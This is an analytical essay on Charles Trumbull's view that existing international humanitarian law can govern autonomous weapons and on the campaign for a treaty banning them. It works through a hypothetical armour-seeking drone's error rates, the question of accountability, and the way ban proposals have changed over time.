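# Charles Trumbull's case against a new preemptive ban treaty on autonomous weapons

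## The dispute over a treaty and where Trumbull stands

An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Governments have argued for more than a decade over whether such weapons need their own treaty or the existing law of armed conflict is enough. Most states now want new, binding rules, but the United States, Russia and other military powers have resisted them. Charles Trumbull, a former US State Department lawyer who teaches law at the University of South Carolina, argued in 2020 that existing law could regulate these weapons adequately. He still prefers that states clarify existing law before making new rules, but since 2024 he has also urged the US government to help shape a limited treaty.

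### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In *Considering a Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons*, Trumbull (2024) uses the broad definition above, which he attributes to most countries and to the International Committee of the Red Cross. The Israeli Harpy drone meets this definition. Israel's military commissioned it to search for and destroy enemy radars, and once activated it finds them on its own, according to the law review article *AWS, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020). People decide to launch it and what kind of object it will search for, but nobody picks the particular radar.

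South Korea's SGR-A1 is a sentry system on the border with North Korea. Its sensors find and track possible targets, but a human has to start any use of lethal force, so *Autonomous Weapons* (Trumbull, 2020) classes it as semi-autonomous. Trumbull puts homing munitions in the same group because they steer themselves only towards targets that an operator has selected.

France's definition is much narrower. It requires an autonomous weapon to be able to change its own rules of operation, particularly those for engaging targets, beyond a set framework of use. The Harpy would probably not count. Under the broad definition, a ban could cover weapons already in arsenals (Trumbull mentions missile defence systems as well as the Harpy), while under the French one it might cover nothing that any army now owns. Trumbull doubts that a bright line is possible, because autonomy comes in degrees and a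 weapon can have it in one function, such as navigation, but not in another. For that reason he avoids the term diplomats use, "lethal autonomous weapons systems", which he finds confusing and loaded with "political baggage".

### The rules already in force

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties to a war may fight. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, codifies the rules most relevant here. Trumbull discusses several of them in a 2025 post for the Lieber Institute, *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

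The rule of distinction allows attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Some objects, such as tanks, are military objectives by nature. A bridge or phone mast is one only while its location, purpose or use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage, so its status can change from day to day. Proportionality forbids attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The duty to take precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets and to take feasible steps to limit civilian harm.

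A fourth duty applies before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Article 36 of the Protocol requires each party to review any new weapon and determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Trumbull notes that very few states do this, and the United States, India, Pakistan, Turkey and Israel have no such obligation because they never joined the Protocol. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. It also accepts distinction and proportionality as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The basic targeting rules therefore bind every military power, but some of the states most likely to build new weapons are not bound to review them in advance.

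All of these rules address people. A machine has no legal duties, and a commander cannot transfer hers to it, a position Trumbull has held since 2020. He and treaty supporters agree on this, but they disagree about whether someone who activates an autonomous weapon can make the judgements that distinction and proportionality require when she may not know which object it will strike, where, or when. Trumbull thinks she often can, given the right design and conditions of use. Treaty supporters are much less confident.

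### How the dispute reached Geneva

The campaign for a ban began in November 2012, when Human Rights Watch (2012) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons outright, so that states could not even develop or produce them. They argued that such weapons could not tell soldiers from civilians well enough or weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and that it would be hard to hold a commander, programmer or manufacturer responsible for what the weapons did.

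As Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* recounts, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition the organization coordinated, launched in April 2013. A month later Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, called for national moratoria. In November, 117 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold a meeting of experts the next spring. The CCW is a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, so its parties can in principle add one for a new weapon.

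Three annual expert meetings followed. In 2016 the parties made the talks more formal by setting up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. The official timeline kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, shows how slowly the group then worked. It affirmed ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019. In 2021 it met for twenty days and adopted no substantive report. In 2023 it converged on the idea that states must not use any of these weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. This agreement is thin, because using a weapon in breach of IHL is already unlawful.

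Most states, along with the Red Cross and many campaign groups, say that existing law is insufficient. They argue that a weapon that seeks out its own targets may behave in ways that nobody can adequately predict or explain, in which case the humans involved cannot make the assessments the law requires or properly answer for the result. They also argue that it is morally wrong for an algorithm to determine who lives or dies. The minority, which includes most of the major military powers, replies that distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to any weapon, and that "smart" weapons generally endanger civilians less than "dumb" ones. In 2020 Trumbull also recorded their concern that a ban would be hard to verify or enforce, because much of the technology has civilian uses and comes from private companies.

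The CCW's voting rule has kept this division unresolved. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, but in the CCW a single objecting state can block a mandate or a decision, as the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* explains. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a resolution that Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, cites as evidence of broad support for international controls on AI weapons. Three weeks later, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states behind a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The CCW's 128 parties still gave no specific mandate to negotiate one because the United States and others objected, according to a Swissinfo report reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

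The rule also benefits treaty supporters, though it frustrates them. The states that are building the weapons have agreed to whatever the CCW does adopt. Supporters can move to a forum that votes by majority, but those states may ignore the resulting treaty.

### What "preemptive" meant

Human Rights Watch called for a preemptive ban on fully autonomous weapons, which it said in 2012 "do not yet exist". Many experts expected them in 20 to 30 years. Steve Goose, its arms director, wanted to stop them before they appeared in national arsenals because he thought states would be harder to persuade once they had invested in the technology. Governments had agreed in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons in advance, and Human Rights Watch (2015) proposed that process as a model.

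Even in 2012, "preemptive" was a slightly awkward fit. Human Rights Watch wanted to ban weapons that could choose and fire on targets without human intervention, which is very close to the broad definition that Trumbull applies to the Harpy. It treated the systems that armies had already deployed as "precursors" to such weapons. So whether the ban was preemptive depended partly on whether those systems counted as autonomous weapons.

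Reports from Ukraine have since made the word harder to defend. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which draws on an investigation by *The New York Times*, describes these as the first documented civilian deaths from a drone with autonomous AI targeting. According to *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), from the Norwegian technology site Tu.no, Ukrainian investigators believe that the Russian military programmed in an approximate target, such as a petrol station. They believe that on arrival the software looked for objects it had learned to recognise, such as propane tanks, and steered the drone at one with no pilot involved.

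The claim comes from one side in a war, so the physical evidence matters. The newspaper photographed the wreckage and the Nvidia computing module inside it. Nvidia confirmed that the pictures show its product but pointed out that the chips have many uses, and a chip alone does not prove that software chose the target. The unencrypted data that Ukrainian analysts recovered from drones that failed to explode is better evidence. It includes images from the flight and code that showed what kinds of object the system had trained on. In *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), the phrase "fully autonomous" is still a little strong for a weapon that people had sent to a chosen place, but a drone that picks the final object by itself does meet the broad definition.

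An earlier claim comes from the Ukrainian side. *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник* (Сизов, 2026) relays a *New Scientist* report in which the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi describes an experiment near Bakhmut about two years before. He says that Ukrainian drones lost contact with their operators on entering a set area, then searched for targets and attacked on their own. He also says that destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers were there afterwards. The claim rests on the word of a man who develops such technology, and he says the method has not been widely used.

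If even the Russian case holds up, a ban on autonomous weapons in the broad sense would come after their first use and would ask armies at war to give something up, which Goose hoped to avoid. A ban could still be preemptive for more advanced machines, such as the ones Trumbull imagined in 2020 that would assess for themselves what is a military objective. The change is awkward for Trumbull too, because his advice to clarify the law before adding to it is easier to follow while the weapons are hypothetical. Campaigners have adjusted their case to the change. Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots told reporters in November 2026 that autonomous weapons technology "is being deployed on the battlefield" and argued that delay puts civilians at risk, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

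### Trumbull's career and the movement in his position

Trumbull came to the subject as a negotiator. His CV lists two periods in the State Department's Office of the Legal Adviser, from 2008 to 2013 and from 2016 to 2024, with three years in between working to close the Guantanamo detention centre. He advised on the law of war and served on the US delegation to the CCW, later as its deputy head while posted to the US mission in Geneva. He became a law professor in 2024. In 2025 he advised Ukraine's defence ministry, through the Defense Institute of International Legal Studies, on its policies for weapons reviews and autonomous weapons.

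He was still a government lawyer when his 2020 article appeared, though he wrote it "in his personal capacity", according to The Regulatory Review's *Autonomous Weapons Under International Humanitarian Law*. His job is relevant to weighing his conclusion, because the government also held existing law to be sufficient, and a serving official has less freedom than an academic to conclude otherwise. This doesn't refute his argument, since anyone can check a claim about what Additional Protocol I permits against the text. His later record also doesn't look like that of a government spokesman. In December 2025 he published an article titled "The Administration's Boat Strikes are Crimes Against Humanity".

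The 2020 article is the fullest statement of the view that existing law can regulate these weapons. Trumbull argued that IHL does not prohibit them as a category and that states should stop debating a ban and work out how to apply the law they have. He acknowledged that this would be difficult, because technology was "rapidly outpacing the more glacial evolution of IHL" and machine decisions would strain rules written for human ones. He thought a universal testing standard impractical and recommended that states develop non-binding good practices instead.

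By October 2024 the politics had changed, and Trumbull now judged a treaty "seemingly inevitable". The UN secretary-general had called for a binding instrument by 2026, and in 2023 the parties to the CCW had told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Trumbull wrote that the GGE would ideally first build shared understandings, promote good practice and identify gaps in the law, but he thought this unlikely. He therefore argued that the United States should take part in negotiations, even if it never joined the resulting treaty, and press for a limited agreement centred on weapons reviews, testing and training.

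Much of this is a change of tactics, because his preferred order of work stayed the same, but some of it is substantive. He now thought a treaty could usefully make compulsory the safeguards he had wanted as voluntary practice in 2020. He also criticised the US insistence on existing law, the argument closest to his own earlier one, for ignoring domestic politics in other countries and the "expressive function of international law". He allowed that new rules "may be warranted" for weapons that the drafters of 1977 had not contemplated.

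Trumbull's November 2025 post for the Lieber Institute at West Point does not address the treaty question. It grew out of a symposium of lawyers and technical experts, and he wrote it mainly for people who design weapons or set their performance requirements. He argues that using an autonomous weapon is not unlawful merely because the operator does not know exactly what it will hit or when. Whether the use is lawful depends on what the weapon can do and on how and where the operator uses it. He therefore says designers must give operators the means to exercise judgement, for instance by letting them limit the area and hours in which a weapon may attack. He illustrates this with a hypothetical drone that targets armoured vehicles and sometimes mistakes a school bus for one.

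## The existing-law argument, tested on a hypothetical drone

The school bus example tests an argument that Trumbull set out at length five years earlier. In the opening pages of his 2020 article, he sets aside the question of whether a machine could ever make the judgements that the law requires of people, which he regards as technical and speculative. His case therefore requires only that people can make lawful decisions about fairly unsophisticated machines.

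### The argument of 2020

IHL bans weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or are inherently indiscriminate, whatever their target. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of his article, Trumbull argues that engineers could design autonomous weapons with neither quality. The legal question at this stage is mainly about a weapon's design, not its effects in a particular scenario. His claim is hard to fault, but it only rules out the view that autonomy alone makes a weapon illegal. It doesn't establish that any given weapon is lawful to use.

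In The Regulatory Review's account, because the duties stay with humans, accountability moves from the soldier with a gun to the people who develop and deploy the weapon. The legal test is whether their decisions were reasonable given the information they had at the time of the attack, and more than one response to the same situation can be acceptable. Lawyers call this the Rendulic rule, after a judgment in the post-war trial of Wilhelm List and other German officers. Under it, a commander who bombs a house full of civilians has not necessarily broken the law if she had good grounds to think it was an enemy headquarters.

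Trumbull concedes that autonomy makes this test harder to apply. A weapon may do something after launch that nobody predicted, which weakens the link between the decision to deploy it and the deaths that follow. A weapon that learns in the field may behave differently from the version the testers saw. Judging a commander normally means asking what other commanders would have done in her place, but few have experience with such weapons. The relevant knowledge is also scattered among programmers, testers, intelligence units, weather forecasters and the weapon's own sensors. Trumbull calls this the "distributed knowledge problem" and, according to The Regulatory Review, thinks it will make individual blame difficult to assign.

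Trumbull's remedies, which The Regulatory Review also summarises, begin with asking whether someone acted recklessly when nobody clearly intended a war crime. States would help define recklessness by developing norms of professional behaviour and national rules of engagement. Where individual fault is hard to establish, he thinks more emphasis on state responsibility would help. For testing, he proposes non-binding good practices, including quality control, failsafes and training, and suggests the CCW's protocol on explosive remnants of war and the Pentagon's directive on autonomy as models.

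This reasoning is somewhat circular, because the recklessness standard needs a benchmark of normal conduct, and militaries will acquire one largely by using the weapons. The first commanders to use them, and the first civilians near them, will not benefit from that benchmark. National rules of engagement can also differ, so one army may treat as routine a risk that another considers reckless.

### The drone and its error rates

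In a 2025 Lieber Institute post, Trumbull applies this reasoning to a hypothetical drone with stated error rates. An operator sends the drone to loiter over a chosen area for a set period. If its software classifies something as an enemy armoured vehicle, the drone dives into it and explodes. In testing, it correctly identifies 99 percent of armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Trumbull says this risk at first seems legally and morally unacceptable, because destroying one armoured vehicle is a relatively modest military gain.

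How often the drone would hit a bus depends on which vehicles are on the roads. Trumbull gives no figures for that, so the counts below are illustrative. They cover many launches because each drone destroys itself when it attacks.

| Armoured vehicles detected | Buses detected | Correct strikes | Strikes on buses | Share of strikes that hit buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 19.8 | 3 | 13% |
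| 5 | 100 | about 5 | 10 | 67% |
| 5 | 5 | about 5 | 0.5 | 9% |

The drone and its software are the same in every row. With 20 armoured vehicles and 30 buses, about one strike in eight hits a bus. With 5 armoured vehicles and 100 buses, two in three do. A strike is equally likely to hit either when there are roughly ten buses for each armoured vehicle. A commander who knows the drone is "99 percent accurate" but doesn't know the mix of traffic therefore knows very little about what it will do to civilians.

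She would also need to know whether the one-in-ten error occurs independently on each pass. If it does, a bus that passes under the drone ten times has about a 65 percent chance of being struck. If the error instead comes from something fixed, such as a bus's shape or paint, repeated passes add little risk, but some buses are in danger every time.

Trumbull's answer is that the operator can set limits on the drone's use. She can fly it at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus. She can find out where the schools are and program the drone not to fly within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of them, which should also protect buses parked there, because the drone strikes by diving into its target. In a town she can choose a smaller munition. If these limits kept 95 of the 100 buses in the second row out of the drone's reach, it would hit about one bus for every ten armoured vehicles, as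 in the third row.

These measures address different risks. Night flying protects children, but because an empty school bus is still a civilian object, flying at night helps with proportionality much more than with distinction. The exclusion zones do reduce mistaken attacks. The smaller munition protects people standing near a real armoured vehicle but offers little protection to the passengers of a bus the drone hits. Trumbull concludes that with the limits in place the operator can be confident the drone "will not strike civilian objects or cause excessive collateral damage". That is slightly stronger than his figures allow, since the software would still misidentify one in ten of the remaining buses.

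But the example shows why Trumbull judges legality by how and where a weapon is used, as well as by the weapon itself. The drone's trouble with buses hardly matters over open country with no civilian traffic. He had made the same point in 2024, writing that weapons unable to distinguish civilian from military objects in all circumstances could still be lawful outside densely populated areas.

### Where buses are in wartime

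The limits assume that buses keep a peacetime timetable, and in a war zone they may not. Schools close, and local authorities may need the buses to evacuate people, preferably in the dark. Drivers may park well away from any school. Wood (2026) notes in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that both Russia and Ukraine have used civilian vehicles for logistics, medical evacuation and rapid assaults. A bus carrying assault troops may be a lawful target because of its use, whereas one carrying patients is not. Software that looks for the signature of an armoured vehicle cannot show the operator which kind of bus it has found.

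The error rate may also change after testing. In the Lieber Institute post, Trumbull himself warns that a system trained on synthetic data may perform differently in a new environment, and that a system that keeps learning while active may change its behaviour. If the drone was tested in daylight, moving to night operations could mean fewer people on each bus but a larger share of buses misidentified. The drone could also misidentify other vehicles. Wood mentions farm and construction machinery, which some anti-tank weapons can mistake for armour, and a 500-foot zone around a school would not protect a tractor outside it.

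Trumbull lists several advantages of autonomous weapons, including that they can work where communications are poor and find targets whose location the operator doesn't know. A harder problem is that she will often know little about civilian traffic in those places too, and what she does know can be out of date by the time of the strike. Trumbull describes a weapon that searches for tanks for 24 hours over 100 square miles and might find one in an empty field or in a city street. Shrinking the area and the hours makes the civilian risk easier to assess, but it also removes part of the reason for having the weapon.

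The claim that existing law applies still stands. A commander who relies on a school timetable in a town under evacuation has probably not made a reasonable judgement, and the duty to take feasible precautions already covers her mistake. But the law will therefore quite often forbid her to launch. Winter (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, asks for safeguards much like Trumbull's, including fixed mission parameters, a clearly defined area of operation and operators who can anticipate the weapon's effects. He also asks for a deactivation mechanism, and thinks it safest if an operator controls the weapon directly and can intervene. An operator with a video link might recognise an evacuation bus in the last seconds, whereas Trumbull's limits all take effect before anyone knows the bus is there.

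### Judging the weapon or the attack

Opponents of these weapons say the technology is at fault, and Human Rights Watch (2016) thought it unwise to assume that the weapons could one day satisfy the rule of distinction. Wood replies that this misreads the rule, which regulates attacks, and that a rifle or an artillery shell cannot recognise a civilian either. In his view, a commander should ask whether a system is predictable enough for the mission at hand.

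The law does contain a test for the weapon itself, because it treats an attack as indiscriminate if it uses a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* points out that it is hard to see how a significantly unreliable or unpredictable system could pass this test. Trumbull's drone would probably pass, since in the right place an operator can count on it to find armour. A much worse drone that struck every bus it detected might also pass, if an operator could use it where there were no buses. Most of the protection against weapons of this kind therefore has to come from the rules on particular attacks.

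Wood's hypothetical goes further than Trumbull's. He supposes that an enemy command centre in a city is valuable enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths, and that between five and ten civilians usually work inside. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed quadcopter would kill the soldiers, whom it recognises by their combat dress, and probably three to five civilians, because its software sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the quadcopter must be too, and that the duty to minimise civilian harm would require the attacker to choose the quadcopter. Some would object that the quadcopter, unlike the bomb, aims at the civilians it kills. Wood answers that only people carry out attacks, so the person who launches the quadcopter is attacking the command centre, and the machine is merely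 executing a process.

This is persuasive when a commander has already identified a building to attack, but less so for Trumbull's loitering drone, which takes off before anyone has picked a particular objective. If it hits a bus on a road with no armoured vehicle nearby, it is hard to describe the dead passengers as incidental casualties of an attack on something else. Wood would probably treat the enemy armour in the area as the objective, because he says that an anti-tank weapon that may hit construction vehicles can still be lawful if the armour matters enough and no more discriminate weapon is available. Trumbull more cautiously wants the operator to reduce the danger to buses before launch, and does not suggest that destroying a tank could justify killing a bus full of children.

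In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) object to using autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, even assuming the weapons can follow IHL as well as soldiers do, or better. IHL permits a soldier to kill enemy combatants but doesn't oblige him to. They cite George Orwell's account of holding his fire in the Spanish Civil War because the man in front of him was half-dressed and holding up his trousers as he ran. A machine would not hesitate in this way, so widespread use of autonomous weapons could mean that force is always used to the full extent the law allows. Shany and Shereshevsky therefore want a person to be able to intervene during the engagement itself, which Trumbull's limits do not provide for.

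They concede a good deal to Trumbull about existing law. Without a specific agreement to outlaw autonomous weapons, they find it difficult to assert that the law prohibits using them, though they see some support for a human-control requirement in the principle of humanity and more in human rights law. They also allow that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their objection. Their moral point seems stronger against a machine that replaces a rifleman than against one that replaces artillery, since a gunner who fires at a vehicle beyond the horizon already cannot see the people he is firing at.

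### Who answers for the bus

Suppose the commander has done everything Trumbull asks, and the drone still destroys an evacuation bus. In *War torts*, Crootof (2016) argues that autonomous weapons will inevitably commit serious violations of IHL without any human acting intentionally or recklessly, and that no one can, or should, be criminally liable in such cases. She distinguishes these from cases prosecutors could already charge, in which someone programmed a weapon to commit a violation or recklessly sent an indiscriminate weapon into a city.

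Command responsibility fills the gap poorly, as Crootof explains. The doctrine can make a superior guilty of failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime, on a standard close to gross negligence. But a machine has no intent, so there is no underlying crime for the superior to prevent. She also cannot punish the machine, and may be unable to stop it in time. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* adds that a system acting at machine speed may cause harm before a commander has any warning, and that the delay between authorisation and attack lets her disclaim knowledge of what the weapon did.

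Trumbull's recklessness standard works well enough in the clearer cases. Crootof quotes the Red Cross's commentary on the Additional Protocols, which describes a reckless person as one who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". A commander who has read the test report and launches over a busy town at the start of the school day fits that description, but one who launches at night, with current intelligence and exclusion zones, probably does not.

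The distributed knowledge problem returns in the cases between these. The tester knows that the drone misidentifies one bus in ten but has never heard of the town, while the operator knows the town but may not know the error rate. Neither has knowingly accepted the risk to the people on the bus. The training that Trumbull recommends would help by giving the operator both facts, but if training is only good practice, each military can decide how much to provide. *Warfare* (2026) observes that an operator who chose to use the system may be a better candidate for blame than the tool, but that blame can seem unfair when the machine did something unpredictable.

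The statute of the International Criminal Court may also require more than recklessness. Unless another provision applies, its Article 30 requires intent and knowledge, and for consequences this includes awareness that they "will occur in the ordinary course of events". An operator who accepts a 10 percent risk of hitting a single bus hardly has that awareness, but a general who approves the whole campaign might. If the drones are going to detect 100 buses, and each detection carries an independent 10 percent risk, the chance that no bus is hit is less than one in 30,000. The case for knowledge would then be strongest against the general, even though he is furthest from any particular strike.

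Trumbull's other remedy is state responsibility, which does not generally depend on anyone's guilty mind. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, explains that the conduct must be attributable to the state and must breach one of its obligations. Attribution is easy here, because the commander is an organ of the state and the decision to deploy was hers, but breach is harder to establish. Pacholska thinks it defensible to say that an attack on civilians resulting from an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate the principle of distinction. She acknowledges that some scholars read the rule as objective, so that a mistake would be no excuse, but finds modest support for her reading in state practice and in a 2005 award of the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission.

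Pacholska illustrates this with villagers who flee an attack at night, carrying machetes for protection, and approach a military base. An automated defence system flags them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, they wrongly confirm hostile intent, and he authorises fire. If he could not feasibly have done more to verify the target, the state has broken no rule and bears no responsibility. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires without separate confirmation. Pacholska finds a breach in this case because the commander did not do everything feasible to verify the target.

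On this reasoning, if an operator could have checked a video feed before the drone dived at the bus, the state may be responsible for sending a drone that did not wait for her. If enemy jamming made a check impossible, the state has a better claim that its mistake was reasonable. Pacholska also quotes a stricter view, that people who cannot foresee that a weapon will engage only lawful targets cannot meet their obligations. On that view, Trumbull's drone could lawfully fly only where there was practically no chance of meeting a bus.

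Trumbull can fairly reply that the same gap exists for ordinary bombs, and Pacholska agrees that it comes from IHL and not from AI. Trumbull says that the law does not impose strict liability for harm to civilians. But even if every official followed his advice, no one would be legally answerable to the families of the bus passengers. Pacholska suggests that states might accept responsibility for the conduct of fully autonomous weapons as they do for that of their own organs, and Crootof proposes a regime of "war torts" that would make states liable. Either proposal would change the law. The case of the night-time bus seems to reveal one of the gaps that Trumbull wants states to identify before they make such changes.

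## The proposed ban, Trumbull's objections and the treaty he would accept

Campaigners think states can act before they finish looking for such gaps. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) renewed the organization's 2012 call for an absolute ban on fully autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons that select and engage targets "without meaningful human control over individual attacks".

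Human Rights Watch wanted an absolute ban partly because it expected armies that owned autonomous weapons to use them outside the places or purposes the rules allowed. It saw this pattern with cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Their defenders used to say that an army could lawfully fire them at a lone military target in an empty desert, but armies then used them in populated areas in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Human Rights Watch also feared that repressive governments and armed groups would ignore the rules altogether. A ban would cover development and production too, whereas IHL mostly governs use.

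Human Rights Watch also did not accept that people could exercise enough control when they design and launch a weapon. An attack has to be proportionate in the conditions at the time of the strike. A commander who judges this at launch relies on a programmer's prediction of how the weapon will behave in circumstances that neither of them has seen. Nobody could prove whether engineers would solve this problem, so Human Rights Watch borrowed the principle from environmental law that uncertainty is no excuse for delay when the harm may be irreversible.

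### The Martens Clause

The moral objection to these weapons has some basis in law. In 1899 the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed a clause to break a deadlock at the Hague Peace Conference over the powers of occupying armies. In cases that no treaty covers, the modern version in Additional Protocol I keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

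In 2018 Human Rights Watch argued that fully autonomous weapons would go against both humanity and public conscience. It said that humanity requires compassion and respect for human dignity, and that a machine cannot feel compassion or understand dignity. In its view, even a weapon that never hit a civilian would reduce the people it killed to objects. As evidence of public conscience, it pointed to open letters, government statements and opinion polls. A 2015 survey it had cited earlier found that 56 percent of 1,002 respondents from 54 countries opposed the weapons. That sample averaged fewer than twenty people per country, so it is weak evidence of world opinion, but an Ipsos poll published in 2019 found 61 percent opposed across 26 countries.

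Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal effect. On the narrowest reading, it is a reminder that an act may break customary law even if no treaty forbids it, while on the widest, it makes any weapon that offends humanity or public conscience unlawful. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position, arguing that lawyers should interpret doubtful rules in line with both standards.

The clause applies only to cases that treaties do not cover. It would therefore add little if Trumbull's main argument is right and distinction, proportionality and precautions already govern every use of an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch replies that those rules cover the weapons only in general terms, because their drafters could not have imagined a machine choosing its own targets. Trumbull does not discuss the clause in his 2024 article, but he partly accepts this premise when he says that the drafters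 of 1977 had not contemplated such weapons.

The clause is probably more useful as a reason to make new law than as proof that the weapons are already illegal. States banned blinding lasers in 1995 without agreeing that the lasers broke the core rules of IHL. According to Human Rights Watch, shared horror at the idea of these lasers helped bring about the ban.

### How the proposal changed

By 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted more than a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In a statement to the CCW published by Human Rights Watch (2019), it called for a treaty that would also "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force". The Harvard clinic had drafted the elements of such a treaty, and the Campaign adopted them. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) describes the treaty's design.

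The treaty would apply to every weapon that selects and engages targets by processing sensor data. States would have a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force. They would ban weapons that by their nature operate without such control, for instance because machine learning makes their effects unpredictable. They would also ban weapons that use data such as weight, heat or sound to identify people as targets. Other weapons covered by the treaty would stay legal, but states would have to take specific steps, called positive obligations, to keep them under human control.

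In a separate 2020 chapter, Human Rights Watch explained what makes control meaningful. An operator should understand the weapon and its surroundings and have time to deliberate. The weapon should be predictable and reliable, and should allow a person to intervene after activation. There should be limits on what it targets, where it operates and how long it runs. No single measure is enough, but each increases control.

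This is a smaller retreat from the ban than it looks, because weapons without meaningful human control would still be illegal. Human Rights Watch had already said in 2018 that requiring such control was "effectively equivalent" to banning weapons that lacked it. The regulation applies to weapons that the earlier ban would mostly not have covered. The larger change is in what counts as control. In 2016, people had to control the selection of targets in each attack, while the 2020 list also counts limits on time and place.

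That change would probably favour the hypothetical drone Trumbull described five years later. The treaty would apply to the drone because it picks targets from sensor data. But it looks for armoured vehicles, and its operator knows the error rates and restricts the area and hours, so it would probably fall outside both prohibitions. The positive obligations might still require a radio link so that the operator could call it off. The 2016 proposal would probably have made the drone illegal, because nobody controls the individual attack.

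The two groups still use this structure. According to the 2024 essay *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the Campaign wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use with meaningful human control, and those "designed or used to target people", and to regulate the rest. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) calls for "a legal instrument" and says anti-personnel systems "must be prohibited". The Campaign counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and urges willing states to go ahead without the others.

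In January 2026 Human Rights Watch asked the GGE to prohibit weapons that target people and "systems that inherently lack meaningful human control". It would also accept the draft's phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", because it thought how the concept was characterised mattered more than the term. By September Human Rights Watch (2026) was willing to defer the ban on targeting people until negotiations began.

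### Banning a category of weapon

In his 2024 article, Trumbull considered three treaty designs, which states could combine: a ban on some category of autonomous weapon, a duty of human control, and due diligence requirements. Human Rights Watch had published its main arguments years earlier, in reply to other critics such as Michael Schmitt, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman. Matching those arguments to Trumbull's objections is a reconstruction, since neither side was answering the other.

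Trumbull thinks a ban on autonomous weapons as a category is unlikely to succeed. He says states knew what they meant by landmines and cluster munitions, but after years of talks they have no accepted definition of an autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch replies that definitions usually come last. The first draft of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty took its definition from an older CCW protocol, and negotiators were still debating it at the final conference. The talks on cluster munitions began with a commitment to ban those that "cause unacceptable harm to civilians", and states did not settle which ones that covered until the end. This is a good answer to anyone who wants a definition before negotiations start, but it is less reassuring about the outcome, because the choice between the French and the broad definitions could decide whether the Harpy is legal.

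Trumbull doubts that states can draw a bright line around autonomy, and he sees nothing wrong with the capability itself. Autopilot has made flying safer, and autonomy could make weapons more precise. He worries about poor technology and careless use, but neither defines a class of weapon that states could ban in advance.

Campaigners can reply that treaties already ban functions. The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits mines that a person sets off by stepping on them or coming near, but not mines that a soldier detonates by remote control, because the soldier can see who is there and decide. Human Rights Watch reads this as a rule about control. The comparison works well for a ban on weapons that target people, since inspectors could in principle check what the software is meant to recognise. It works less well for a ban on weapons that lack meaningful control "by their nature", because someone would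 still have to define how much control is meaningful.

On precision, Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 that a semi-autonomous weapon can use much the same tracking technology and leave the decision to fire with a person. Autopilot is a slightly awkward example for Trumbull here, because a pilot can take over from it. But a remote operator needs a working link, and Blanchard points out in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that autonomous weapons appeal to armies partly because they can operate where the signal is lost.

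Someone who objects to autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity would still object however precise the weapons became. The Campaign wants to prohibit weapons like Wood's imaginary quadcopter, which recognises soldiers by their combat dress and kills fewer civilians than a bomb would. A state that obeyed the prohibition could put a human operator in charge of the quadcopter. If jamming made that impossible, the state would have to bomb the command centre or leave it alone, and bombing it would be worse for the civilians inside.

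### The landmine comparison

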